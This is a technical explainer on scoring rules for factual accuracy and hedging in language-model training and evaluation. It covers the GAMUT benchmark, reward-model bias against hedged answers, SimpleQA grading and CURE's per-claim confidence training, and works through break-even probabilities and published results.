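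The paper attributes the gap to groups in which every attempt fails. The model learns nothing from a binary reward in these groups, while partial credit still ranks the attempts. On factual questions, a model can avoid failing by making fewer claims, which earns the full reward but may leave the question unanswered. The proof checker, by contrast, rejects a program that does nothing.

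## GAMUT: charging more for a false claim than for an omission

A model can satisfy an all-or-nothing reward by claiming very little. A checklist of wanted facts prevents this by giving no credit for silence, but it also rewards guessing at every item. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) tried to balance these two incentives with GAMUT, a benchmark that Meta released in August. GAMUT gives 0 for a missing fact and −2 for a contradicted one.

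### From an outline to a checklist

GAMUT has 1,813 questions that somebody wearing smart glasses might ask about an object in view. In one, the wearer looks at a plate of jollof rice and asks what the dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, proposed the questions, and annotators accepted, revised or discarded them. The same model then researched each question on the web and drafted an outline of a complete answer. A small in-house team revised the resulting checklists in two rounds, verifying them against the cited web pages.

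The outline records how the wanted facts fit together. Some facts stand alone, and others form a strict list, in which every item is required. A flexible list requires only enough items from a pool, such as at least two of seven dishes that use a certain ingredient. The outline can also include processes, whose steps must come in order, and relationships between two things. Fixed rules turn the outline into short checks, about 15 per question. The seven dishes become one check for naming at least two of them and a less important check for each dish. Chen and colleagues use two stages because a flat list can't describe the structure of a good answer, but AI judges grade simple checks more consistently.

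An AI judge then gives each check one of four verdicts. The examples, taken from the judge's instructions, are for a check that asks for the plant species *Daviesia longifolia*.

| Verdict | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meets | 1 | "Daviesia longifolia" |
| Partially meets | 0.5 | "a Daviesia species" |
| Missing | 0 | The answer doesn't name the plant |
| Contradicts | −2 | "Bossiaea ensata" |

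Each check belongs to one of three tiers: answer-critical, valuable or context. The score for a tier is

(met + 0.5 × partial − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partial + missing + 2 × contradicted)

where each word stands for the number of checks with that verdict. A contradiction counts as two checks in the denominator, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. The final score weights the three tiers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

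### When another claim pays

If an answer meets five of a tier's ten checks and misses the other five, it scores 5/10, or 0.5. If the model attempts one of the missed checks and gets it right, the score rises to 6/10, or 0.6. If it gets it wrong, the score falls to (5 − 2)/(4 + 5 + 2), or 3/11, which is 0.27. The model can gain 0.1 or lose 0.23, so it breaks even when its probability of being right is 0.23/0.33, or about 0.69.

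More generally, let s be the current score and D the denominator. A correct attempt adds 1/D. A wrong one subtracts 2 from the numerator and adds 1 to the denominator, so it costs (s + 2)/(D + 1). The two balance when the claim's probability of being true is

(s + 2)/(s + 3 + 1/D).

| Checks in the tier | Current answer | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 contradicted, 5 missing | 0.56 |
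| 10 | All missing | 0.65 |
| 10 | 5 met, 5 missing | 0.69 |
| 10 | 9 met, 1 missing | 0.73 |

GAMUT's denominator makes the break-even probability depend on the rest of the answer, whereas a flat penalty of 2 would fix it at 2/3, the same threshold that KnowRL's credit for abstaining produces. With a single check, a wrong attempt scores −2/2, or −1, so the break-even probability is 1/2. It rises towards 0.75 as the answer improves. As with factual precision, the threshold is lowest for the worst answers, though it varies much less.

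In the example of five likely claims and three guesses, suppose one tier has eight checks, one for each claim. The expected score is then 0.53 for the five-claim answer, 0.32 for the eight-claim answer, and 0 for an empty answer. The rule therefore favors stating the likely claims and leaving out the guesses, and it doesn't need a KL penalty to prevent empty answers.

The scoring is more lenient on linked guesses. If the model isn't sure what the dish in the photo is, all its claims about ingredients and preparation may be right or wrong together. With six checks, a correct identification could score 1 and a wrong one −12/12, or −1, so describing the dish raises the expected score whenever the identification is more likely right than wrong. A single guess at one of the six, with the others left blank, raises it only if the guess has a probability above 0.63 of being right. Because the score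 can't fall below −1, each further contradiction lowers it by less than the one before.

### Credit for being roughly right

GAMUT also gives less credit for vague claims. Under the judge's instructions, "around 270" meets a check for an engine size of 269 cubic inches, a range of 250 to 300 partially meets it, and 340 contradicts it. By the same standard, "Mary married in the 1550s" should earn half a point where the checklist specifies 1554.

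In the ten-check example, a vague but true claim raises the score from 0.5 to 0.55. If the decade is certain, naming a year instead raises the expected score only when the year's chance of being right is above about 0.85. Training on this score would therefore reward a model for giving the year when it is likely enough to be right and the decade otherwise. That is a better incentive than the one created by judges who prefer vague answers outright. However, a false vague claim lowers the score as much as a false exact one, so making a vague claim is better than saying nothing only if it has at least a 0.82 chance of being true.

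These incentives depend on the judge separating vague claims from wrong ones, but its instructions are inconsistent about this. They list wrong dates as contradictions but also count an answer with "wrong specifics" as partially meeting a check. If the judge gave half a point to half of all wrong guesses, the break-even probability in the ten-check example would drop from 0.69 to 0.47.

### Fourteen models and three judges

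Chen and colleagues tested 14 models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the main judge. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Partial | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9 | 54.9 | 12.1 | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 52.1 | 11.5 | 30.5 | 5.9 |
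| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 12.9 | 32.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5 | 38.4 | 13.5 | 43.2 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7 | 12.6 | 54.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 39.8 | 8.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.3 | 22.9 | 11.7 | 57.9 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.1 | 21.1 | 11.3 | 59.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7 | 27.3 | 10.6 | 50.7 | 11.5 |
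| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8 | 17.8 | 10.0 | 65.1 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 68.3 | 8.3 |

Every model makes far more omissions than contradictions, so omissions account for most of the points lost. Part of the difficulty is recognizing the object. When the question included the object's name, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7 and GPT-4o's rose from 34.2 to 56.5.

The penalty can still change the ranking. Qwen3-VL 235B met nearly ten percentage points more of the checks than GPT-4o but ranked just below it, because Qwen contradicted 8.7% of them while GPT-4o contradicted 3.4%. Applying the formula to the totals, without the tiers, puts GPT-4o ahead 28 to 26. With a penalty of 1, Qwen would be ahead 37 to 33.

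Chen and colleagues compared the Gemini judge with other AI judges but didn't report how often it agreed with people. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking as Gemini, with every score within 1.8 points. Qwen3-VL 235B was more lenient but kept roughly the same order. Chen and colleagues conclude that no judge favored its own answers, which fits the Gemini and Claude results. But Qwen raised its own score by 11 points and that of a smaller Qwen model by 9.3, the two largest increases it gave any model.

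Changing the judge also can't reveal a bias in the checklists, because all three judges used the same ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted them, and Gemini models took first, second and fourth place. The human revisions and web evidence reduce the risk of bias, but the checklists may still favor facts that Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to mention.

### Telling the model the penalty

A model taking GAMUT doesn't know how many checks there are or how many it has met, so it can't work out the threshold. Under the proposal that Kalai and colleagues made in 2025, each question would instead state a confidence target t and the matching penalty of t/(1 − t). With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), or (p − t)/(1 − t), on average, so answering pays only when p is above t. A target of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3. (The 2025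 paper prints 2, which would set the target at 2/3.)

Rewarding abstention can create the same incentive. If a correct answer earns 1, a mistake 0 and an abstention t, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the probability of being correct, is above t. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on SimpleQA with the scoring stated this way. It also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives average scores with a penalty of 1.

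| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and the safeguard helped further. The safeguard would have looked harmful under plain accuracy with no stated rule, where it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61. But the models were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

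An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, trained one model on randomly chosen confidence targets, but the model did not learn to follow them. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this largely to GRPO, which divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right and two are wrong, the right ones get 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects these values only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

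He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards for high targets, which would otherwise have dominated training. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still well below the 0.9 target. A score like GAMUT's takes many different values, so the same division wouldn't erase its penalty as completely.

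### One target, many claims

The confidence target was designed for questions with one answer. A grader could apply it to a long answer as a whole or to each claim in it, and a model would learn very different things from each.

If the target applies to the whole answer, and any false claim makes the answer wrong, a target of 0.75 just allows the five-claim answer, which has a 0.77 chance of containing no error. "I don't know" is better than the eight-claim answer, which has a 0.10 chance. At a target of 0.9, even three of the likely claims are too many, because the chance that all three are true is 0.86. A single claim scores best because a short correct answer earns the same point as a long one.

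Applying the target to each claim separately gives every claim the same threshold, whatever else the answer contains. With a target of 0.75, the five-claim answer scores 4 on average and the eight-claim answer scores 1. The model can abstain on a claim by leaving it out. But the total has no upper limit, so every filler claim adds a point. Unlike recall at a fixed number of claims, GAMUT avoids this by crediting only facts on its list.

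### Who sets the price of an error

Setting a penalty means judging how much harm a false claim does compared with the good a true one does. Chen and colleagues chose −2 so that a cautious answer would outrank a confidently wrong one, but they don't derive the number from any estimate of harm. Kalai and colleagues argue that a penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm varies too much with the question, the application and the user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary targets as long as the instructions state them, because a model can then adapt to each one. This is reasonable for a test, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a target in ordinary use, so a developer still has to choose a default.

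One penalty also can't suit every claim. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false capacity limit for an elevator, where an overestimate is especially dangerous. GAMUT's tiers do little to solve this, because they multiply the gain from a correct claim as well as the loss from a false one. In an answer that meets half of six critical checks and half of four context checks, a new contradiction lowers the final score by 0.21 in the critical tier and 0.05 in the context tier, but the break-even probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.67. A grader who scores each claim separately would need a penalty of 19 to demand 0.95 confidence for a drug dose, and a penalty of 1 to demand 0.5 for a wedding year.

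GAMUT scores only the claims its checklist covers. A true and useful fact that the checklist's makers didn't think of earns nothing, which discourages filler but also discourages including unusual knowledge. Flexible lists, which appear in 86% of the questions, give credit only for the options they include, so naming a valid dish outside the seven listed doesn't change the score.

A false claim also goes unpenalized if it contradicts nothing on the list. An answer could name two correct dishes and five invented ones and still pass the check for naming at least two. If a checklist for Mary's biography covered her parents, marriage and religious policy, a made-up quarrel with an ambassador would not lower the score. Training on this score alone would teach a model to be careful about the facts it expects on the list, but not about the rest of the answer. A developer could check the remaining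 claims separately and penalize the false ones, but that would require the web searches and claim-by-claim verdicts that the checklist was meant to avoid.

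## How hedged answers are scored

When a model is uncertain about a fact, its answer can state the fact anyway, leave it out, or hedge, as in "she was probably born in 1950". The hedge gives the reader the year and a warning to check it. Whether a model learns to hedge depends on how graders score that warning.

According to *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), a fair scorer should rank an unhedged correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and an unhedged wrong one. Answers next to each other in this order may tie.

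The gaps between the four scores determine when hedging helps. Suppose a hedge lowers the score by g points when the claim is right and raises it by s points when the claim is wrong. If the claim has probability p of being right, hedging changes the expected score by (1 − p)s − pg. When s and g are both positive, hedging raises the expected score if p is below s/(s + g).

Suppose a plain correct claim scores 1, a hedged correct one 0.8, a hedged wrong one −0.4 and a plain wrong one −1. If p is the probability that a claim is correct, hedging has a higher expected score than stating the claim plainly when p is below 0.75, and a higher one than leaving it out, which scores 0, when p is above 0.33. In the example of five likely claims and three guesses, the best answer states the five plainly and hedges the three, for an expected 5.1 points. Stating all eight plainly earns 4.5, as does giving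 only the five, and hedging all eight earns 4.3. Training a model on these scores would therefore reward it for writing "probably" before its guesses but not before its likely claims.

If a scorer marks a hedge down even when the claim is wrong, s is negative and hedging never pays.

### Reward models prefer a flat error

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models against this order. Three were Skywork models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. The questions came from four sets: PlausibleQA (factual questions), GSM8K-MC (school maths), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks). Each answer had a plain version, "The answer is X", and a hedged version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

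The table shows the published results averaged over the four sets. The first pair of columns shows how often a model scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one, which a fair scorer should do more than half the time. The second pair shows how many percentage points less accurate a model was at picking the right answer over a plain wrong one when the right answer was hedged. "After" means after a correction the researchers tried.

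| Reward model | Preferred hedged error, before (%) | After (%) | Accuracy lost, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34 | 46 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5 | 60 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13 | 64 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26 | 70 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5 | 60 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

On average, all five models scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by 22.6 points when the right answer was hedged. The only exception on a single set was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. DeBERTa's small loss of accuracy is not evidence that it scores hedged answers fairly, because it could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones even without hedges.

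Skywork-Llama-8B led a public leaderboard of reward models at the time, yet it scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 46% of the time. It scored a right answer higher without the hedge 98% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged right and wrong answers correctly, and almost as often (94%) when it had ranked them incorrectly.

The correction doesn't require retraining the reward model. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers and computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for hedged and plain answers separately, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then replaced each answer's list, h, with h − (u·h)u, where u is that direction scaled to length 1. This removes the part of h that lies along u.

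After the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of a right answer 65% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 39% of the time when it hadn't. The correction made it penalize hedges less where its own ranking was wrong, which is roughly what fair scoring requires. Its average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. But Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on the corrected scores. Training depends on the size of the reward as well as on which answer scores higher, so a model trained on these scores might still hedge too little, or start to hedge too much.

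### A bias in the preference data

The bias probably comes at least partly from the human judgements used to train reward models. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for weakeners, such as "I'm not sure", and strengtheners, such as "I'm certain". Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so annotators did not generally prefer expressions of certainty.

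In direct comparisons, annotators chose plain text 9% more often than strengthened text, and weakened text 9% less often than plain text. Weakened text also did 8% worse than strengthened text, which is evidence that annotators disliked doubt in particular.

These figures don't control for accuracy. Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so annotators may have rejected some hedged texts for being wrong or unhelpful. They may also have accepted some confident texts that contained errors, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive text.

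Zhou and colleagues also tested the DeBERTa reward model, which was trained on these datasets. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with strengtheners and −1.86 for statements with weakeners. Among the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models they compared, versions trained with human feedback used more strengtheners than weakeners, while the base models used more weakeners. This fits the idea that training on human preferences discourages hedging, though those versions also differed from the base models in other ways.

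Leng and colleagues (2025) found a related bias by adding confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and checking which ratings got the highest scores from reward models. Fein and colleagues repeated the test with "low", "medium" and "high". The correlation between the rating a reward model scored highest and whether it had picked the right answer was at most 0.35, and almost zero for DeBERTa.

### AI judges with the right answer in front of them

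A grader who only needs to check whether an answer matches a reference answer should be able to ignore hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with five AI judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models. GPT-4o added phrases expressing doubt or confidence to answers that people had already labelled correct or incorrect, and human annotators checked that the edited answers read naturally.

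The table shows how often the two Llama judges marked GPT-4's answers correct. There were 844 right answers and 156 wrong ones.

| Judge | Plain right (%) | Hedged right (%) | Hedged wrong (%) | Plain wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 12.8 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 23.8 | 32.1 |

The smaller judge accepted incorrect answers without a hedge more often than correct answers with one, despite having the reference answer. The larger judge was much less biased, but it also accepted fewer answers when they were hedged, whether they were correct or incorrect. A model trained on either judge's verdicts would never gain by hedging. Strengtheners, which express certainty, had a smaller effect than hedges, lowering the smaller judge's acceptance of correct answers to 90.1%.

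Weakeners also affected judges that chose between two answers. When the researchers added weakeners to a stronger model's answers, more than 30% of the judges' preferences switched to a weaker model's answers. These judges are now old, and the bias was smaller in larger models, so current judges may well do better.

Human judges in the same study showed no such bias and based their verdicts on correctness. This is consistent with the preference data, because those annotators had to choose the better text, and a hedge can make a text less useful without making it less correct.

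### What claim extractors do with "probably"

Claim-level grading adds an earlier step that can remove a hedge. Before anyone checks "she was probably born in 1950", an extractor must decide whether the sentence contains a claim and how to word it.

Song and colleagues' extraction prompts for VeriScore exclude hypotheticals, opinions and advice, but they don't mention "probably". In one worked example, a sentence contains a quotation from the basketball player Kevin Garnett and speculation that NBA history might have been different, and the extractor keeps only the quotation. Given "she was probably born in 1950", the extractor could skip the birth year as speculation, extract "she was born in 1950" without the hedge, or keep the whole statement.

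*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives more explicit instructions. Its extractor must keep hedge words such as "can" and "may" inside the claim, but leave out speculation. In one example, a writer says that a city plan "will likely destroy local businesses" and suspects a political motive, and the correct output is an empty list. Another example keeps the claim that a chemical is "potentially carcinogenic". Under these rules, the extractor should keep "she was probably born in 1950" with its hedge, but might drop "I suspect she was born in 1950". It also skips statements about what the model cannot find, so admitting ignorance neither raises nor lowers the score.

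*CREDENCE* (2026) also tells its extractor to preserve a statement's modality, meaning how firmly it is asserted. Its automatic check looks for 27 reporting verbs, such as "said" and "alleged", and isn't designed to detect a missing "probably".

If the hedge is kept, the checker has to decide how much error it allows. If a source gives 1952, a strict checker would reject "she was probably born in 1950", while a lenient one might accept it because of the "probably". Even people disagree about such wording. When Song and colleagues asked three annotators whether search results supported the claim that certain traits "can be chosen", two said yes. The third called the evidence inconclusive because the wording in the results was only that parents "could" choose them.

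### Short answers and the SimpleQA grader

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes the full grading prompt for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The prompt allows three verdicts, which are correct, incorrect and not attempted. A response that names Barack Obama's daughters but expresses uncertainty is correct, while a response that says his child may be called James is incorrect. "She was probably born in 1950" therefore gets the same verdict as "she was born in 1950".

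A hedge can help with numbers, however. If the right figure is 120,000, the prompt's rules make "100k" incorrect but "around 100k" not attempted. A model could therefore benefit from putting "around" before every figure, provided the grader still accepts "around 120k" as correct, which seems likely.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, revised the questions and the grading prompt. They ran the old grader ten times on each response and read the responses whose grades varied most. Soft refusals and hedges were among the patterns it graded inconsistently. The new prompt accepts a response that mentions several candidates if it finally commits to the right one. A response that never commits counts as not attempted, whereas the old prompt had marked a similar list of guesses incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* is still used, for example in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual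 learning in frontier models.

The new rule stops a model from earning credit by listing guesses until one is right. It also gives "either 1950 or 1951" the same verdict as "I don't know", although the first answer tells the reader much more. (The column headed "Hedged" in the published results counts all responses that were not attempts, so it leaves out hedged guesses that commit to an answer.)

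Both versions of the test combine the verdicts into an F-score. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted, it equals

2c/(2c + 2i + n).

Declining a question adds 1 to the score's denominator, while attempting it adds 2 to the denominator and, if the answer is right, 2 to the numerator. As with F1@K, attempting a question gives a higher expected score than declining when the chance of being right is above half the current score. That threshold is about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.6 on *SimpleQA Verified*. Training on this score would encourage a model to answer even when its answer is probably wrong, and adding "I think" to the guess would not affect the score.

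### What each treatment teaches

The table applies these treatments to the eight-claim example. Under every rule, a claim stated without a hedge scores 1 point if correct and −1 if wrong, and stating all eight claims this way earns 4.5 points on average. The fourth row takes half a point off any hedged claim, as a simple stand-in for a biased reward model. The last row uses the scores from the start of this section.

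| Treatment of a hedged claim | Right | Wrong | Only the guesses hedged | All eight hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip it | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Ignore the hedge | 1 | −1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Accept it even if wrong | 1 | 1 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Take off half a point | 0.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Give smaller rewards and penalties | 0.8 | −0.4 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

If hedged claims are skipped and the score is a sum of points, a model has a reason to hedge anything with less than a 0.5 chance of being true, which seems sensible. Factual precision creates a different incentive. A skipped claim is removed from both the numerator and the denominator, so a model raises its precision by hedging every claim that is less reliable than the average of those it states plainly. It can repeat this until only one plain claim is left. A biography that says "Mary was a human being" and puts "probably" before everything else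 would have perfect precision, but the reader would get the same warning about facts the model knew well and claims it had guessed.

Including recall has the opposite effect. If the extractor skips hedged guesses, the answer gets the same score as if the model had left them out. With K = 8, the five-claim answer has a lower expected F1@K than the eight-claim one, so training would teach the model to state its guesses without hedging.

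If a factual score ignores hedges, whether the model keeps hedging depends on the rest of the reward. A developer who added a reward model like Skywork-Llama-8B to such a score would probably end up with a model that rarely hedges. Accepting every hedged claim is worse, because it rewards the model for hedging everything, including statements it believes are false.

### When a hedge deserves a penalty

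The reward models could be defended on the grounds that a needless hedge makes an answer less useful. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think 2 + 2 is 4" is a worse answer than "4", and all five models penalised hedged errors most heavily in the maths set, where hedging is often out of place.

Zhou and colleagues used a game to measure the harm from needless hedges. Players saw questions about obscure capital cities, along with answers from an AI agent called Marvin. For each answer, they chose whether to rely on it or look it up later. Relying on a right answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1, and looking it up earned nothing. Each version of the game had 25 players and 50 rounds.

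When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin also hedged five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right choice 66% of the time in those rounds and 98% afterwards. In a third version, Marvin gave five wrong answers confidently. Players made the right choice 76% of the time early on, but this rose only to 86% afterwards, and they became more willing to rely on answers that Marvin had hedged. False confidence therefore did less harm than needless hedging at first, but its harm lasted longer. With so few players, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

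Leaving out a needed hedge can mislead people even when the model doesn't claim to be certain. In one test without feedback, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on statements that expressed certainty. When answers expressed uncertainty, participants chose to look up about 90% of them.

The reply therefore justifies scoring an unhedged correct answer above a hedged correct one, which the fair order already allows. The reward models often scored an unhedged error above a hedged correct answer or a hedged error, and the reply doesn't justify that.

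A grader cannot tell that a hedge was needless just because the claim was right. If a model hedges only claims with a 0.5 chance of being true, about half will be right, and the hedges on those were still warranted. Deducting a little from every hedged correct claim is reasonable as long as hedged errors lose less than unhedged ones, because the model then scores better by hedging when it is really unsure.

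How much a hedge should change an answer's score depends on what the reader would do with the warning. If a player in the game looked up every hedged answer and relied on every plain one, the player would neither gain nor lose points from a hedged answer. Compared with a plain answer, a hedge would lose the player 1 point when the answer is right and save 1 when it is wrong, so Marvin should hedge when the chance of being right is below 0.5. If relying on a wrong answer lost the player 9 points, as it might with a drug dose, Marvin should hedge when that chance is below 0.9. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend a lower threshold for confident language in entertainment than in critical work.

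## Training models to state their confidence in each claim

A numerical confidence is easier to score than a phrase like "probably in 1556", which doesn't show a grader how likely the model thinks the date is. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) at the University of Michigan trained models to list their claims and give each one a confidence between 0 and 1. Their method, CURE, also penalizes the model by a fixed amount for every claim it makes.

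A model trained this way first reasons about the question, noting how sure it is of each fact, and then writes the list of claims. One of the worked examples used to create its training data concerns the Haymarket riot in Chicago in 1886. The claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before has a confidence of 0.4, while the claim that they killed several has 0.95. Once the list is written, the system drops every claim with a confidence below a threshold, normally 0.8, turns the rest into prose, and prints each claim's confidence after it.

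### A fixed cost per claim

The reward is the sum of z − ε over all the claims on the list, where z is 1 if VeriScore finds support for the claim and 0 otherwise, and ε is the penalty for including a claim. Adding a claim with probability p of being true changes the expected reward by p − ε, so it raises the expected reward only if p is greater than ε. This threshold doesn't depend on the rest of the answer, whereas under precision or GAMUT's formula it changes with the quality of the other claims.

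In the example of five likely claims and three guesses, the expected rewards are:

| Cost per claim | Five claims | Eight claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −1.75 |

Stating all eight claims is best at a penalty of 0.4, and stating only the five is best at 0.6. At a penalty of 1, a claim is worth making only if it is certain, as under the all-or-nothing reward. Liu and Wang tried penalties from 0 to 1 and found the best balance of accuracy and recall at 0.6. At 1, the model became too cautious and recall fell.

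Filler still raises the score, since a claim that is certain to be true adds 0.4 after a deduction of 0.6. To discourage filler, an answer gets −1 if it breaks the required format or fails automatic checks of its relevance, verifiability and consistency with the model's reasoning. None of these checks covers repetition. An answer could earn a reward for both "Mary married in 1554" and "Mary married in the 1550s", and the vague claim earns as much as the exact one.

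The fixed −1 for breaking the format can also be higher than the expected reward for following it. Ten claims that each have a 0.45 chance of being true, roughly the untrained model's accuracy on biographies, have an expected reward of −1.5, so a model that made all ten regardless would do better by breaking the format.

### Why squared error rewards honest confidence

The reward for true claims ignores the stated confidence, so confidence needs a score of its own. A common choice is squared error, also called the Brier score. If the model states a confidence of q, the error is (1 − q)² when the claim is true and q² when it is false. For a claim with probability p of being true, the expected error is

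p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

For a given claim, the model can change only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. Stating 0.5 for one of the three guesses gives an expected error of 0.25, and stating 0.95 gives 0.45. A score that always rewards honest confidence is called a proper scoring rule. Absolute error isn't one, because a model would minimize its expected error by stating 1 for every claim that is more likely true than false.

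The second term matters when the model chooses its own claims. It is zero for claims that are certainly true or certainly false. A model scored only on its average squared error could therefore score well by filling an answer with truisms marked 1 and obvious falsehoods marked 0.

### Why CURE trains confidence separately

The simplest plan would be to put both aims into one reward, and Liu and Wang tested a version that gives each claim

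z + 1 − (z − q)² − ε.

They used FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke false answers. With 16 sampled answers per question, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 83.9%. But the model learned to state high confidence in nearly every claim, with about 95% of its stated confidences above 0.9. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, rose only from 0.605 to 0.620, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

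Liu and Wang give two explanations. First, as the model improves, most of its claims are true, so stating high confidence nearly always scores well. Second, GRPO compares whole answers that contain different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect which claims were true rather than how well the confidences fit them. Training with GRPO on the confidence score alone left AUROC at 0.602, which supports the second explanation.

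The formula may also be to blame. A model that states its confidence honestly earns an average of p² + 1 − ε per claim, where p is the probability that the claim is correct and ε is the penalty for making it. With a penalty of 0.6, even a claim the model knows to be false earns 0.4 if the model gives it a confidence of 0. The bonus for honest confidence cancels the penalty meant to discourage guessing. Without the extra 1, a claim would raise the average score only if p were above √0.6, or about 0.77, which might have worked better.

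CURE instead trains confidence on pairs of answers with identical claims. For each question, the model writes four answers, and a larger model rewrites the one whose confidences fit its claims worst. The larger model raises the confidence of supported claims and lowers that of unsupported ones, changing nothing else except the reasons given for each confidence. The first model then learns to prefer the rewritten answer. In the last stage, GRPO applies the reward for true claims only to the words of the claims, not to the confidence values.

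*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports another obstacle to joint training. Before any confidence training, three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to maths problems. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so it hardly strengthens confidence values that the model almost never uses. After Qwen3-8B trained on a reward with a squared-error term, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

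To fix this, they first fine-tuned the model on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale. Calibration then improved under all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, four of which train accuracy and confidence together. Joint training can therefore work once a model has learned to use the whole scale, at least for questions with a single answer.

### What CURE achieved

Liu and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the prompts from Meta's earlier study, using about 3,000 for imitation and 4,000 for the later stages. The table shows the model's results after each stage. The untrained model stated no confidences, so its AUROC was calculated from the probabilities it gave to its own words.

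| Stage | Accuracy, LongFact (%) | Accuracy, biographies (%) | AUROC, LongFact | AUROC, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.5 | 45.7 | 0.591 | 0.691 |
| Imitation | 85.1 | 51.5 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Format and relevance | 83.7 | 49.2 | 0.598 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 89.8 | 64.7 | 0.656 | 0.688 |
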